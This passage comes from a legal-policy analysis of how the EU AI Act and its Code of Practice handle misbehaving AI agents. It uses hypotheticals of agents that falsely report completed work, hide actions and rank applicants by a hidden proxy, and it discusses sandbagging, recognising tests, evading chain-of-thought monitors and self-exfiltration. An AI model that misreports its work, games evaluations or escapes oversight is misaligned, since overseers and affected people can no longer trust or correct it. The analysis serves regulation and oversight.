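If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it can choose whichever of the Code's suggested safeguards suit the model. It could remove training examples that teach the model to misdescribe its own reasoning, or train it to report honestly. It could also monitor the model's actions instead of relying on its reports, or initially give access only to customers it has vetted.

After retraining, false reports fall from 30 to 4 in 1,000 runs. The company still has to repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance decision before it can release the model, but it can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

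It must also describe the limits of its safeguards. One limit the Code mentions is that training on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify. In this case, the lower number alone doesn't show whether the model has become more honest or has learned to tell lies that the supervisor doesn't catch.

### What the AI Office receives

The company has to write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office before release. For the office model, the report would have to include:

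- how the company wants the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and the instructions it should refuse;
- the results of all relevant evaluations, including how the company ran and scored them;
- the company's estimate of the risk with and without safeguards;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- a detailed justification for releasing the model, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
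- any available reports by the external evaluators.

The company must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These would probably miss the original problem, because if 3% of reports are false, five random runs have only about a 14% chance of including a false report. The Office can ask for more samples, and the company must provide any runs that materially affect its understanding of the risk. Those would almost certainly include the eight runs in which the model concealed that it had opened other files.

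The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, but the company must send its justification for release without delay. In either case, the Office may see the evidence too late to influence the release. The public sees less, because companies have to publish summaries only when they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

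After release, the company must update its report if something seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. Examples include new tools, a change in the model's propensities, and a near miss (a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't). If the company wanted to let the office model send emails without approval, and this materially changed the risk, it would have to finish a new assessment before offering the feature. For its most capable models, it must also update the report every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

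### A model that copies itself out

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights (its learned parameters) can run the model on suitable computers. Companies usually worry about people stealing the weights, but a model with access to the company's servers might copy its own weights, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

Samwald and colleagues define "insider threats" to include AI models as well as disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Signatories must protect against self-exfiltration and sabotage by models. The main measure is to run models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments such as virtual machines. Other measures would also help, such as encrypting the weights, setting off an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and limiting how fast data can leave the system. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

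The first of two limitations is that these commitments protect the company's own models, not everyone the models might harm. If an agent breaks into another company's servers but leaves its weights where they are, it has not exfiltrated itself. A good sandbox might have prevented the break-in, but the Code's security commitment concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the model. The provider would have to address the danger to outsiders mainly as a risk of loss of control or cyber offence.

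The other limitation is that a signatory doesn't have to follow the security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model, but less sense for self-exfiltration, because a misaligned model could do damage from a stranger's computer even if a better one is available for free. Article 55(1)(d) has no such exemption, so the provider still has to secure the model adequately.

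### How companies have set their thresholds

Two signatories' frameworks from 2025 show how much approaches can differ. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* included two exploratory levels for a model's ability to undermine human control. A model reaches the first level if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. It reaches the second if the company can't rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

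OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 had no threshold specifically for loss of control. The closest was its threshold for AI self-improvement, which depended on how much a model could speed up AI research. The framework treated deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards as areas for further research and set no thresholds for them.

Neither of these versions specified how often a model may deceive its supervisors, though companies revise these documents often and newer versions may differ. The office model's concealed actions would have been evidence about its ability to evade oversight under Google DeepMind's version, but less directly relevant to a formal threshold under OpenAI's.

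### Should companies set their own limits?

A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong interest in choosing a threshold the model doesn't reach. Carey's concern that companies would favour risks they can easily measure also applies here. Companies can more easily measure whether a model can copy a file than whether it is honest, and the Code allows them to define their tiers entirely by capabilities.

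The drafters did not answer this criticism directly in the chairs' statement. They wrote that they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also called for regular updates, perhaps every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office. This suggests a partial reply, which is that the Code is a first version and the authorities can make it more demanding as they learn more.

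The law offers some support for the drafters' approach. Article 56 of the EU AI Act calls for codes that cover the types and sources of systemic risk and the procedures for managing them, but not for a common level of acceptable risk. A common limit would also be hard to set, because nobody knows what rate of false reports would make a model dangerous. A limit of 1% might be far too strict for a model that sorts receipts and far too lax for one that manages a power grid.

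But this uncertainty is also a reason not to leave the decision to the company that profits from the release. The drafters could have required companies to include propensities in their tiers without setting a numerical threshold. As the Code stands, two companies could find the same tendency to deceive in equally capable models and make opposite decisions about release, while each followed its own framework.

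The Commission can correct this by finding that a company's threshold is too lax to satisfy Article 55(1)(b), even if the company has followed the Code. If the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, the Commission can also adopt common binding rules under Article 56. Either course would require officials who can judge a company's tests and arguments for themselves. In July 2025 the chairs urged the Commission to increase its AI safety unit to 100 people, and warned that it would need many more highly qualified staff for the rules to succeed.

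## Can the required tests catch a model that behaves differently when tested?

The required tests can catch some of these models, but they can't show that a model will behave the same way outside the test. The Act relies on evaluations that the provider runs itself or commissions from others. A model that can tell a test from real work, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Researchers use the term sandbagging when a model deliberately underperforms in a test, for example by hiding a dangerous skill.

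A model that behaves differently when tested can cause trouble even if it has no secret plan. It may have learned in training that certain kinds of task are scored strictly, and be more careful with those.

### Why more testing may not help

The office model in the previous section made 30 false reports in 1,000 test runs, and only 4 after retraining. It may have become more honest, or it may now recognise 90% of the test tasks, report honestly on those and lie in 4% of the rest. In the second case, it would make 4 false reports on the 100 tasks it didn't recognise, which matches the company's result. If it also treated all its customers' tasks as real, 4% of its reports to them would be false. That is ten times the measured rate of 0.4%, and worse than the 3% that first worried the company.

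More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem. After 100,000 runs, the company would have about 400 false reports and be very confident in the wrong number.

The size of the error depends on how many tests the model recognises. If it recognised a fifth of them and was always honest in those, its real rate of dishonesty would be about a quarter higher than the measured one.

### What the Code requires of a test

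The binding rule, Article 55(1)(a), requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art but doesn't mention evaluation awareness. The voluntary Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to use techniques that "minimise the risk of model deception during model evaluations", and gives sandbagging as an example of such deception.

This is part of what the Code calls elicitation, which means systematically bringing out what a model can do and tends to do. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, a company might give it more computing time, better tools or extra training on the task. The test also has to match the expected use. If customers will give the office model access to their email and servers, it should have similar access in the test. This makes the result more relevant and the test probably harder for the model to recognise.

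Evaluations also need "external validity", meaning that their results are a fair guide to behaviour outside the test. A company can support this by documenting how the test differs from the real world. For the office model, it might record that the test company's email archive goes back only a week. That record would be useful because the model could use any difference between the test and a real office to recognise that it is being tested.

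The evaluation team needs adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with as few safety restrictions as possible. Access to internal activity could be especially valuable, because a model may be able to control what it writes without controlling the calculations behind it.

The Code also lists "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, among the possible methods. The company could train a copy of the office model to lie only when a task looks real, then give it to its testers without warning them. If the testers missed the lying, the company shouldn't be much reassured when they found nothing wrong with the real model.

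### Outside evaluators and monitoring after release

Independent external evaluators must normally test the model as well, but there is an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Sandbagging could make this exception easier to use. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and a model that hides its abilities might meet this condition because its scores understate what it can do.

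Other conditions reduce this danger. The exception applies only if the company knows of no difference between the models that could reasonably lead to a material increase in risk, and it must allow for measurement errors. A marked rise in evaluation awareness should therefore normally rule out the exception, but only if the company has looked for it.

ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the AI Act. But Article 55 doesn't specifically require outside testers, and the non-binding recital 114, reproduced by the German consultancy DATUREX, refers to using, as appropriate, "internal or independent external testing". The general requirement for outside testing comes from the Code. A provider that hasn't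 signed the Code could argue that its own staff are good enough, though it would still have to convince the Commission.

Signatories must also monitor the model after release. They can collect user feedback, pay people who find faults, or analyse records of the model's activity in ways that protect privacy. Unless the "similarly safe" exception applies, they must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

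- the most capable version on the market;
- that version's written reasoning, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

The company needs these evaluators' permission to train its models on their tests. This matters because a model that has trained on a test is more likely to recognise it. The company also can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

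Monitoring real work avoids some of the problems of an artificial test. If the office model reports that it checked an invoice, the company can look in the logs to see whether it opened the file. But by then a customer may already have relied on the false report.

### How often models recognise tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, published an experiment in which they trained models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. The training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in tests unlike those it had trained on. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that making models more aware of being tested reduced covert behaviour, and making them less aware increased it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from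 models recognising the tests.

In one experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. If the model recognised tests at random, even awareness at the higher rate would distort a measured rate only moderately, as the calculation for the office model shows. However, researchers can easily count only the cases in which a model's output, usually its written reasoning, shows that it suspects a test. A model might also recognise the most important tests most often, because a scenario designed to elicit misbehaviour can look contrived.

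Anthropic reported similar evidence in its September 2025 system card (a document on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

These models were from 2025, and the best models are now far more capable. Recognising a test is a skill, so the problem probably remains.

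### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the office model writes that it will skip a check and claim to have done it, a person or a monitoring program can catch the lie before it reaches a customer. Companies therefore use this reasoning to interpret tests and to supervise models in use. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling this safeguard valuable but "fragile".

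OpenAI has since reported that the safeguard is weaker in its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model in September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform without being detected, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors in certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary text.

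These results mostly show what Astra can do when someone instructs it to evade monitoring, not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

That drop is encouraging, but it's hard to interpret because Astra's reasoning has also become harder to monitor. If some of the flags depended on what the models wrote in their reasoning, fewer flags could mean that Astra behaves better, that it reveals less, or both. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. It has added misalignment monitoring wherever outside customers use Astra with tools.

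According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less worried about Astra than about competitors extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

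The Code requires signatories to tell the AI Office about material changes in the risk landscape, and it gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of relevant information, but it doesn't require them to keep a model's reasoning readable. Signatories must also update their reports if new developments materially undermine the external validity of their evaluations. A signatory that discovered after release that its model had recognised most of the tests would probably have to update its report.

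On 6 November 2026, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Most were about the summer's incidents, but the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The questions suggest that the Commission sees monitorability as relevant to the providers' duties, but they don't mean that it has found a breach.

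### A duty of effort or of result?

No accepted test can rule out scheming, so it's unclear what a duty to use state-of-the-art tests can achieve. Lawyers in many European countries distinguish duties of effort from duties of result. A surgeon has to operate competently but doesn't guarantee a cure, whereas a courier who loses a parcel has failed however careful she was.

Article 55(1)(a) seems to impose a duty of effort, so a provider that used the best available methods wouldn't breach it merely by missing a scheming model.

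The effort has to be considerable, though. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", the methods that providers accept as the best. A signatory therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests are no better. If researchers develop a reliable way to detect evaluation awareness from a model's internal activity, a signatory may have to use it even if no other company does.

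But even the best available test may not satisfy the Code, which also requires evaluation methods to be "appropriate". The Code defines this as suitable and necessary for their purpose, and the definition includes methods that go beyond the state of the art. On a strict reading, a company whose model recognises all its tests doesn't yet have an appropriate way to assess scheming.

One argument that release must wait in such a case is that the Code lets a company proceed only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for flawed tests. The Code's recitals also invoke the precautionary principle, particularly where the scientific data don't yet permit a complete assessment. If a company can't tell whether its model is scheming, it is hard to see how it could call the risk acceptable based on the tests alone.

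The opposing reading is that the best available methods are enough. Article 55 is written for companies that sell models with systemic risk, and it sets out how to manage that risk. If companies had to prove that a model wasn't scheming, nobody could sell an advanced model, and the legislators would hardly have imposed such a ban without saying so. The Code also lets a company go ahead without external evaluators if it searched properly and found nobody qualified, as long as it takes the added uncertainty into account.

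The second reading fits the law better. Under it, a company can release a model without proof that it isn't scheming, but it shouldn't treat good test results as strong evidence of good behaviour if the model probably recognised the test. The office model's real rate of false reports might be 4% rather than 0.4%, so the company should ask whether it could still justify the release at the higher rate. It might be able to if customers' staff check every report against the logs. If they don't, the company needs better tests or stronger safeguards before release.

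The provider therefore has to account for this uncertainty before release by planning for a worse model than the one it measured. If the released model is even worse than the provider planned for, customers and outsiders may be harmed.

### Could a safety case fill the gap?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms write safety cases. In one for an AI model, the developer would explain why the test results justify release and what would prove the argument wrong.

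The office model's developer could argue that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. That argument would be convincing only if the testers had good reason to think they had brought out the model's full abilities, since sandbagging could make a dangerous model look harmless.

Another approach is to argue that the safeguards would stop the model even if it was trying to cause harm. Testers can check this by instructing the model to get past the safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. This argument doesn't depend on whether the model would misbehave unprompted, but it still assumes the model used its full abilities in the test. An argument that relied on monitoring the model's reasoning would be weaker for Astra than for Sol.

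The hardest claim to support is that the model has no tendency to deceive people. The obvious evidence for this is good behaviour in tests, but that evidence is unreliable because the model may be able to tell when it is being tested.

The Code doesn't use the term "safety case", but signatories send the AI Office a similar justification for releasing a model. The justification includes the conditions under which it would fail, and the office model's developer could list signs that the model recognises more than 10% of tests as one of them. If a later check found 15%, the developer would have to update its report.

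A company can still write a persuasive case for a model it wants to sell. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that providers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena argues that nothing requires them to disclose these choices as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This criticism is a little too strong for signatories of the Code, which requires them to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. But the Office has to know what to ask for, and the public may never see what it receives.

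In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify evaluation results. In May 2026, the Commission still depended on companies volunteering access to their models, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Since August, the Commission has had the power to run its own evaluations.

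A model might also recognise the Commission's tests. But if officials can keep their test tasks secret, developers can't train on them, even by accident, so a model will have less chance to learn what they look like.

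## Do the rules for high-risk systems, and the duties of those who use them, cover misbehaviour?

The rules for high-risk systems cover misbehaviour, but only when the misbehaving model is part of such a system. The requirements apply whatever causes the harm, so a provider can't escape them by showing that the model acted on its own. But whether a system is high-risk depends on the use its provider intends, and providers offer most office and coding agents for uses that aren't high-risk. The rules also rely on the company using a system to notice when something is wrong, which is hard if the system misreports its own work. None of these requirements applies before December 2027.

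### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 makes some systems high-risk because of their role in a regulated product, such as a lift, and others because of a use listed in Annex III. For products, the classification depends largely on what counts as a safety component. The definition includes parts whose failure or malfunctioning endangers people or property, so how a system might go wrong can affect whether it is high-risk. The Omnibus narrowed the definition so that a component fulfils a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger. Recital 7 (Official Journal of the European Union) excludes systems that only provide convenience or improve performance. It's unclear how far the failure test still applies. For example, an agent that adjusts a lift's speed to save electricity has no safety function, but it could still hurt someone if it went wrong.

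For the uses in Annex III, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, whether a system is high-risk depends on the provider's intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), having a human make the final decision doesn't change the classification. A tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, as Angene (2026) points out for employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

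Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the list, such as those that do only a narrow procedural task. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, for example by using their personal data to predict how well they will work. A provider can't avoid the rules by dividing the job among several agents. If one agent reads CVs, another scores them and a third writes the shortlist, the European Commission would assess all three as one system.

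A coding agent doesn't obviously fit any of the uses listed in Annex III. An agent that sorts email and books travel doesn't either, unless its provider also offers it for recruitment, credit scoring or another listed use. Misbehaviour, even stealing passwords, wouldn't bring either agent under Annex III.

If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission's draft treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. An agent advertised as an assistant for every department could therefore be high-risk because those departments include human resources. To avoid this, the provider would have to clearly exclude recruitment in all its materials, including advertising.

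Providers may well challenge this in court. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and a provider that never mentions recruitment hasn't clearly specified it. The draft also distinguishes intended use from foreseeable misuse, so a use isn't intended just because it is foreseeable. The Commission has a good case against a company that advertises its agent for every office task, since that includes recruitment, but a weaker case against one that doesn't mention recruitment.

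### What the provider of a recruitment agent must do

Suppose a software company builds a recruitment agent on another developer's general-purpose model. An employer tells the agent to shortlist 100 of 1,000 applicants by skills and experience, and to disregard career breaks. Three hundred of the applicants have had a career break. They are as well qualified as the others, so a fair shortlist would include about 30 of them, but the agent's shortlist includes nine.

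In training, the agent learned that people with unbroken careers tended to get good ratings from their managers, and it now treats an unbroken career as a sign of merit. But it reports that it ranked everyone by skills and experience, as instructed. Applicants with a career break had a 3% chance of being shortlisted, compared with 13% for the others. If most of those with a break are women who took time off to raise children, this could be unlawful sex discrimination.

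The software company's broadest duty is risk management. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, it must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the agent for its intended purpose. The employer used it for that purpose, so nobody has to prove misuse. The duty applies whether the risk comes from biased data, a programming error or a goal the model picked up in training.

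The company has to reduce the risks through design as far as technically feasible, add safeguards where appropriate, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. Before sale, it must test the agent against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. It might, for instance, require the agent to shortlist equally qualified people with a career break at no less than 80% of the rate for everyone else. The agent in the example shortlists them at 23% of that rate, so it would fail.

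This test compares results, so it works even if the agent lies about its reasons. It could still miss an agent that recognised the test and ranked people fairly only during the test.

The company chooses the threshold itself, as developers do under the Code of Practice. Teichmann notes in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numerical limit for harms such as bias. He argues that a company shouldn't deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures can't make the remaining risk acceptable.

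The company's best defence is Article 9(3), which limits the risk management duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. The company might argue that it couldn't have removed a hidden goal from a model it bought from someone else. But it could have withheld employment dates from the agent, or run a program to compare the shortlist with the applicants. The defence would be stronger if the model had hidden its behaviour so well that no reasonable check would have revealed it.

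The company also has to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements in the European Commission's *Article 15*. If it measures accuracy by how often the agent agrees with managers' past ratings, the agent could score very well because it has learned the managers' preference for unbroken careers.

Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased output influences the system's later input. Suppose the agent learns each year from the people the employer hired. If only nine of the 100 people on the shortlist have had a career break, few of the new employees will have had one. Next year's data will then contain hardly any evidence that such people do well, and the agent's mistake may become worse.

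High-risk systems must also withstand errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The cybersecurity rules in Article 15 are less useful here because they require protection against attacks by "unauthorised third parties", and an agent that misbehaves on its own isn't a third party. The Code of Practice treats models as possible insider threats, but that part applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

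Article 14 requires the software company to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, overrule it and stop it. The company must also allow for people's tendency to trust machines too readily. If a recruiter sees only the shortlist and the agent's explanation, she can overrule the agent but has little reason to. The article doesn't mention false reports, but oversight that relies entirely on the agent's own account is hardly effective. The company could also show her a sample of rejected applications and figures for applicants with and without career breaks.

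Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance after sale, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. Article 9 then requires the company to evaluate any new risks that appear in the data. A company that couldn't have foreseen the career-break problem before sale still has to deal with it once it shows up in the data.

It's hard for providers to know how much they must do to comply. European standards should eventually turn the requirements into practical procedures. *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems*, published in February 2026 by the German electrical engineering association VDE, described a newly developed standard for risk management, EN 18228. But providers who follow a finished standard are presumed to conform only after the Commission has published a reference to it in the Official Journal.

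### Is scheming foreseeable?

The Act applies the words "reasonably foreseeable" to both risks and misuse, but defines only reasonably foreseeable misuse. Article 3(13), in Osborne Clarke's copy, defines it as using a system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems". In the copies held by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, that last phrase is missing from the Commission's original proposal but appears in the European Parliament's version.

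The phrase is useful when agents deal with other agents. Suppose an applicant's AI assistant messages the recruitment agent and gets it to reveal what other candidates want to earn. The applicant only asked her assistant to find out about the salary, so no person set out to misuse the recruitment agent. The software company should still have considered this possibility.

Article 3(13) requires someone or something to use the system outside its purpose, so it doesn't fit an agent that goes wrong by itself. The employer used the recruitment agent properly. Article 9 still covers the risks of proper use, but only those that are known or reasonably foreseeable.

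The Act doesn't explain when a risk is reasonably foreseeable. A sensible reading is that the phrase covers what a careful company in the same position would expect, given what is publicly known. Learning a bad proxy for merit clearly qualifies, because Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruitment program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". False reports qualify too, because models have often claimed to have done work they hadn't done.

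Scheming is a harder case. Developers now publish relevant evidence themselves, such as OpenAI's results on covert rule-breaking and evading monitors. Once a developer has published such results, a company that builds a product on its model can hardly claim that nobody could have expected the model to mislead people.

The company could reply that Article 9 concerns the risks of its own system. Much of the evidence comes from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, often with agents that had far more freedom than a program that reads CVs. It's also hard to see what secret aim would lead a recruitment agent to prefer one applicant to another. And if the company used a small, weak model, it might learn little from experiments on the most advanced ones.

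These are good reasons to think the probability is low, but they don't make the risk unforeseeable. Article 9 allows a company to identify a risk, find that it is small and accept it. A company that uses a current frontier model should therefore include scheming in its analysis, while one that uses a much weaker model could probably cover it in a few lines. Both need only consider that the agent might pursue something other than its instructions and hide the fact, not predict exactly how it would do so.

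As a result, developers who publish more about their models' faults create more work for their customers. A company that builds on a model with no published test results has a slightly better excuse for missing a problem, though not a very good one, because research on similar models is usually public.

### What the employer must do

The employer is a deployer, and most of its duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. In the example, it must:

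- use the agent according to the software company's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the agent, again on the basis of the instructions;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the agent.

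The employer must also stop using the agent if it has reason to think that the agent may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. It must then inform the software company and the authorities without undue delay. This rule suits misbehaviour because it applies even when the user has done nothing wrong. Once somebody at the employer notices that only nine people on the shortlist have had a career break, the employer can't keep using the agent while it waits to learn whether the false report was deliberate. If it identifies a serious incident, which can include a breach of discrimination law, it must report the incident immediately.

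The weakness is that the employer's monitoring depends on the instructions. If they tell the recruiter to read the agent's monthly summary, she can follow them perfectly and still not learn that the agent is misbehaving. The software company would be mainly to blame, because it designed poor oversight, but the employer can't leave everything to the software company. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's article published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a common belief among deployers that their duties are "the vendor's job".

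Logs could help the employer because they can record what the agent did as well as what it reported. They might show that the agent calculated the length of every career break before ranking the applicants. However, six months of logs may be too little to reveal a pattern if the employer hires only a few people a year.

The employer probably doesn't have to assess the agent's impact on fundamental rights under Article 27. That duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance. A city council using the same agent would have to describe, before first use, whom the agent might harm and how people would oversee it. According to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025), the Commission planned to provide a template for the assessment. An assessment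 might alert the council to the problem of career breaks, but it couldn't reveal a false report, because the agent wouldn't have ranked anyone yet.

### The same agent outside the high-risk list

Suppose the software company also sells the agent, under another name, as a tool for choosing suppliers. The employer uses it to shortlist haulage firms by price and delivery time, but the agent has learned to prefer firms that have never suspended business. It again reports that it followed its instructions. A good haulage firm could lose its biggest customer as a result, but Annex III doesn't list choosing suppliers as a high-risk use.

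| Duty | Shortlisting job applicants | Shortlisting haulage firms |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and testing before sale (Article 9) | Yes | No |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Yes | No |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Yes | No |
| Monitoring by the provider after sale (Article 72) | Yes | No |
| Oversight, monitoring, logs and suspension by the employer (Article 26) | Yes | No |
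| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | Yes | Yes |
| Telling people they are dealing with a machine (Article 50) | If the agent interacts with people | If the agent interacts with people |
| Duties of the underlying model's provider (Chapter V) | Yes | Yes |

The model and its fault are the same in both cases, but nearly all the duties that could reveal the fault no longer apply in the haulage case. Contract law and other general laws still do. The model's provider also still has safety duties if the model poses systemic risk, but a few badly chosen haulage firms are unlikely to matter much in assessing that risk.

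When the European Commission prepared its proposal for the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. It also considers that agents need no category of their own because the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. The Future Society, a think tank, likewise argued in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025) that the Act applies to agents. It proposed dividing the work of controlling them between the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer. Outside Annex III, however, the Act does little to require the system's provider and the deployer to do their share.

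One argument for the Act's approach is that job applicants can't inspect the agent and may never know why they were rejected, while a company choosing suppliers has its own money at stake, so it has good reason to check the results. Strict rules for every office program would also cost a great deal and prevent little harm.

This argument is less convincing for agents that can send emails, make payments or change files. The harm they can do depends largely on their access, whatever their purpose. An agent that books travel and holds the company's passwords may be more dangerous than one that filters CVs. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but under Article 7 they must belong to one of the eight existing areas. It could add another use in employment, for example, but not a general category for agents with access to company accounts.

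### Why the employer may never find out

The employer in the example had 1,000 applicants, so the difference between nine and 30 was easy to see. Suppose instead that a small firm has 20 applicants, six of them with a career break, and asks the agent for a shortlist of four, which includes none of the six. A random selection would leave them all out about 21% of the time, and the agent's report sounds plausible, so the firm has no good reason to suspect anything.

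The software company could see the pattern by combining results from hundreds of such firms. This is a strong reason to rely mainly on the provider's monitoring, as long as customers can lawfully share the data. The model's developer is even better placed in some respects, because it can run thousands of tests and may be able to inspect the model's reasoning and internal activity. The employer usually lacks both the access and the expertise to do this.

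The employer therefore has to rely on the software company to pass on what the model's developer knows. Under Article 53, the developer must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A tendency to report falsely is surely a limitation. But the minimum contents listed in Annex XII, such as the model's tasks, architecture and input formats, don't include safety test results.

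The Omnibus also strengthened the rules on agreements between providers and their suppliers. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The software company could use this requirement to ask for results on false reports, or for access to test the model itself. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, except those supplying general-purpose models. Breaches of Article 25 can now lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Legal 500.

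Article 13 then requires the software company to give the employer instructions that cover the agent's accuracy, the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it may create risks, and the measures for overseeing it. A useful warning would be specific, such as "The agent may claim to have ignored information that affected its ranking. Compare the shortlist with the full list of applicants every month."

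Information can get lost at either step. The model's developer may describe a fault too vaguely to be useful, or the software company may decide that the fault doesn't affect recruitment. A developer that has signed the Code sends its detailed risk report to the AI Office, but the employer has no right to see it.

### When a company that changes the system becomes its provider

The Act allows responsibility to move when someone changes a model or a system, and the tests for the two are different.

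For models, the Commission considers whether the change significantly affects a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. If the software company uses 10^21 operations to train the model further on hiring records, the threshold is more than 3,000 times what it used.

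Computing power is a poor measure of changes in behaviour, though. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained models further on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and some then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a small modification as significant if it raised the systemic risk. But a company that stayed far below the threshold would probably assume it had no duties as a model provider.

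For high-risk systems, Article 25 makes a company the provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that frequent updates make this hard to apply. If the model's developer releases a new version and the recruitment agent starts to favour different people, the system has changed even though neither the software company nor the employer changed it. The Commission is preparing guidelines on these questions.

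A company also becomes a provider if it changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that sets up its general office agent to rank job applicants could acquire all the duties of a provider, including risk management and testing. The agent's original provider would normally have to help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes. But if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the agent into a high-risk system, it wouldn't have to help, and the employer would have to fulfil those duties with less information about the agent than the original provider has.

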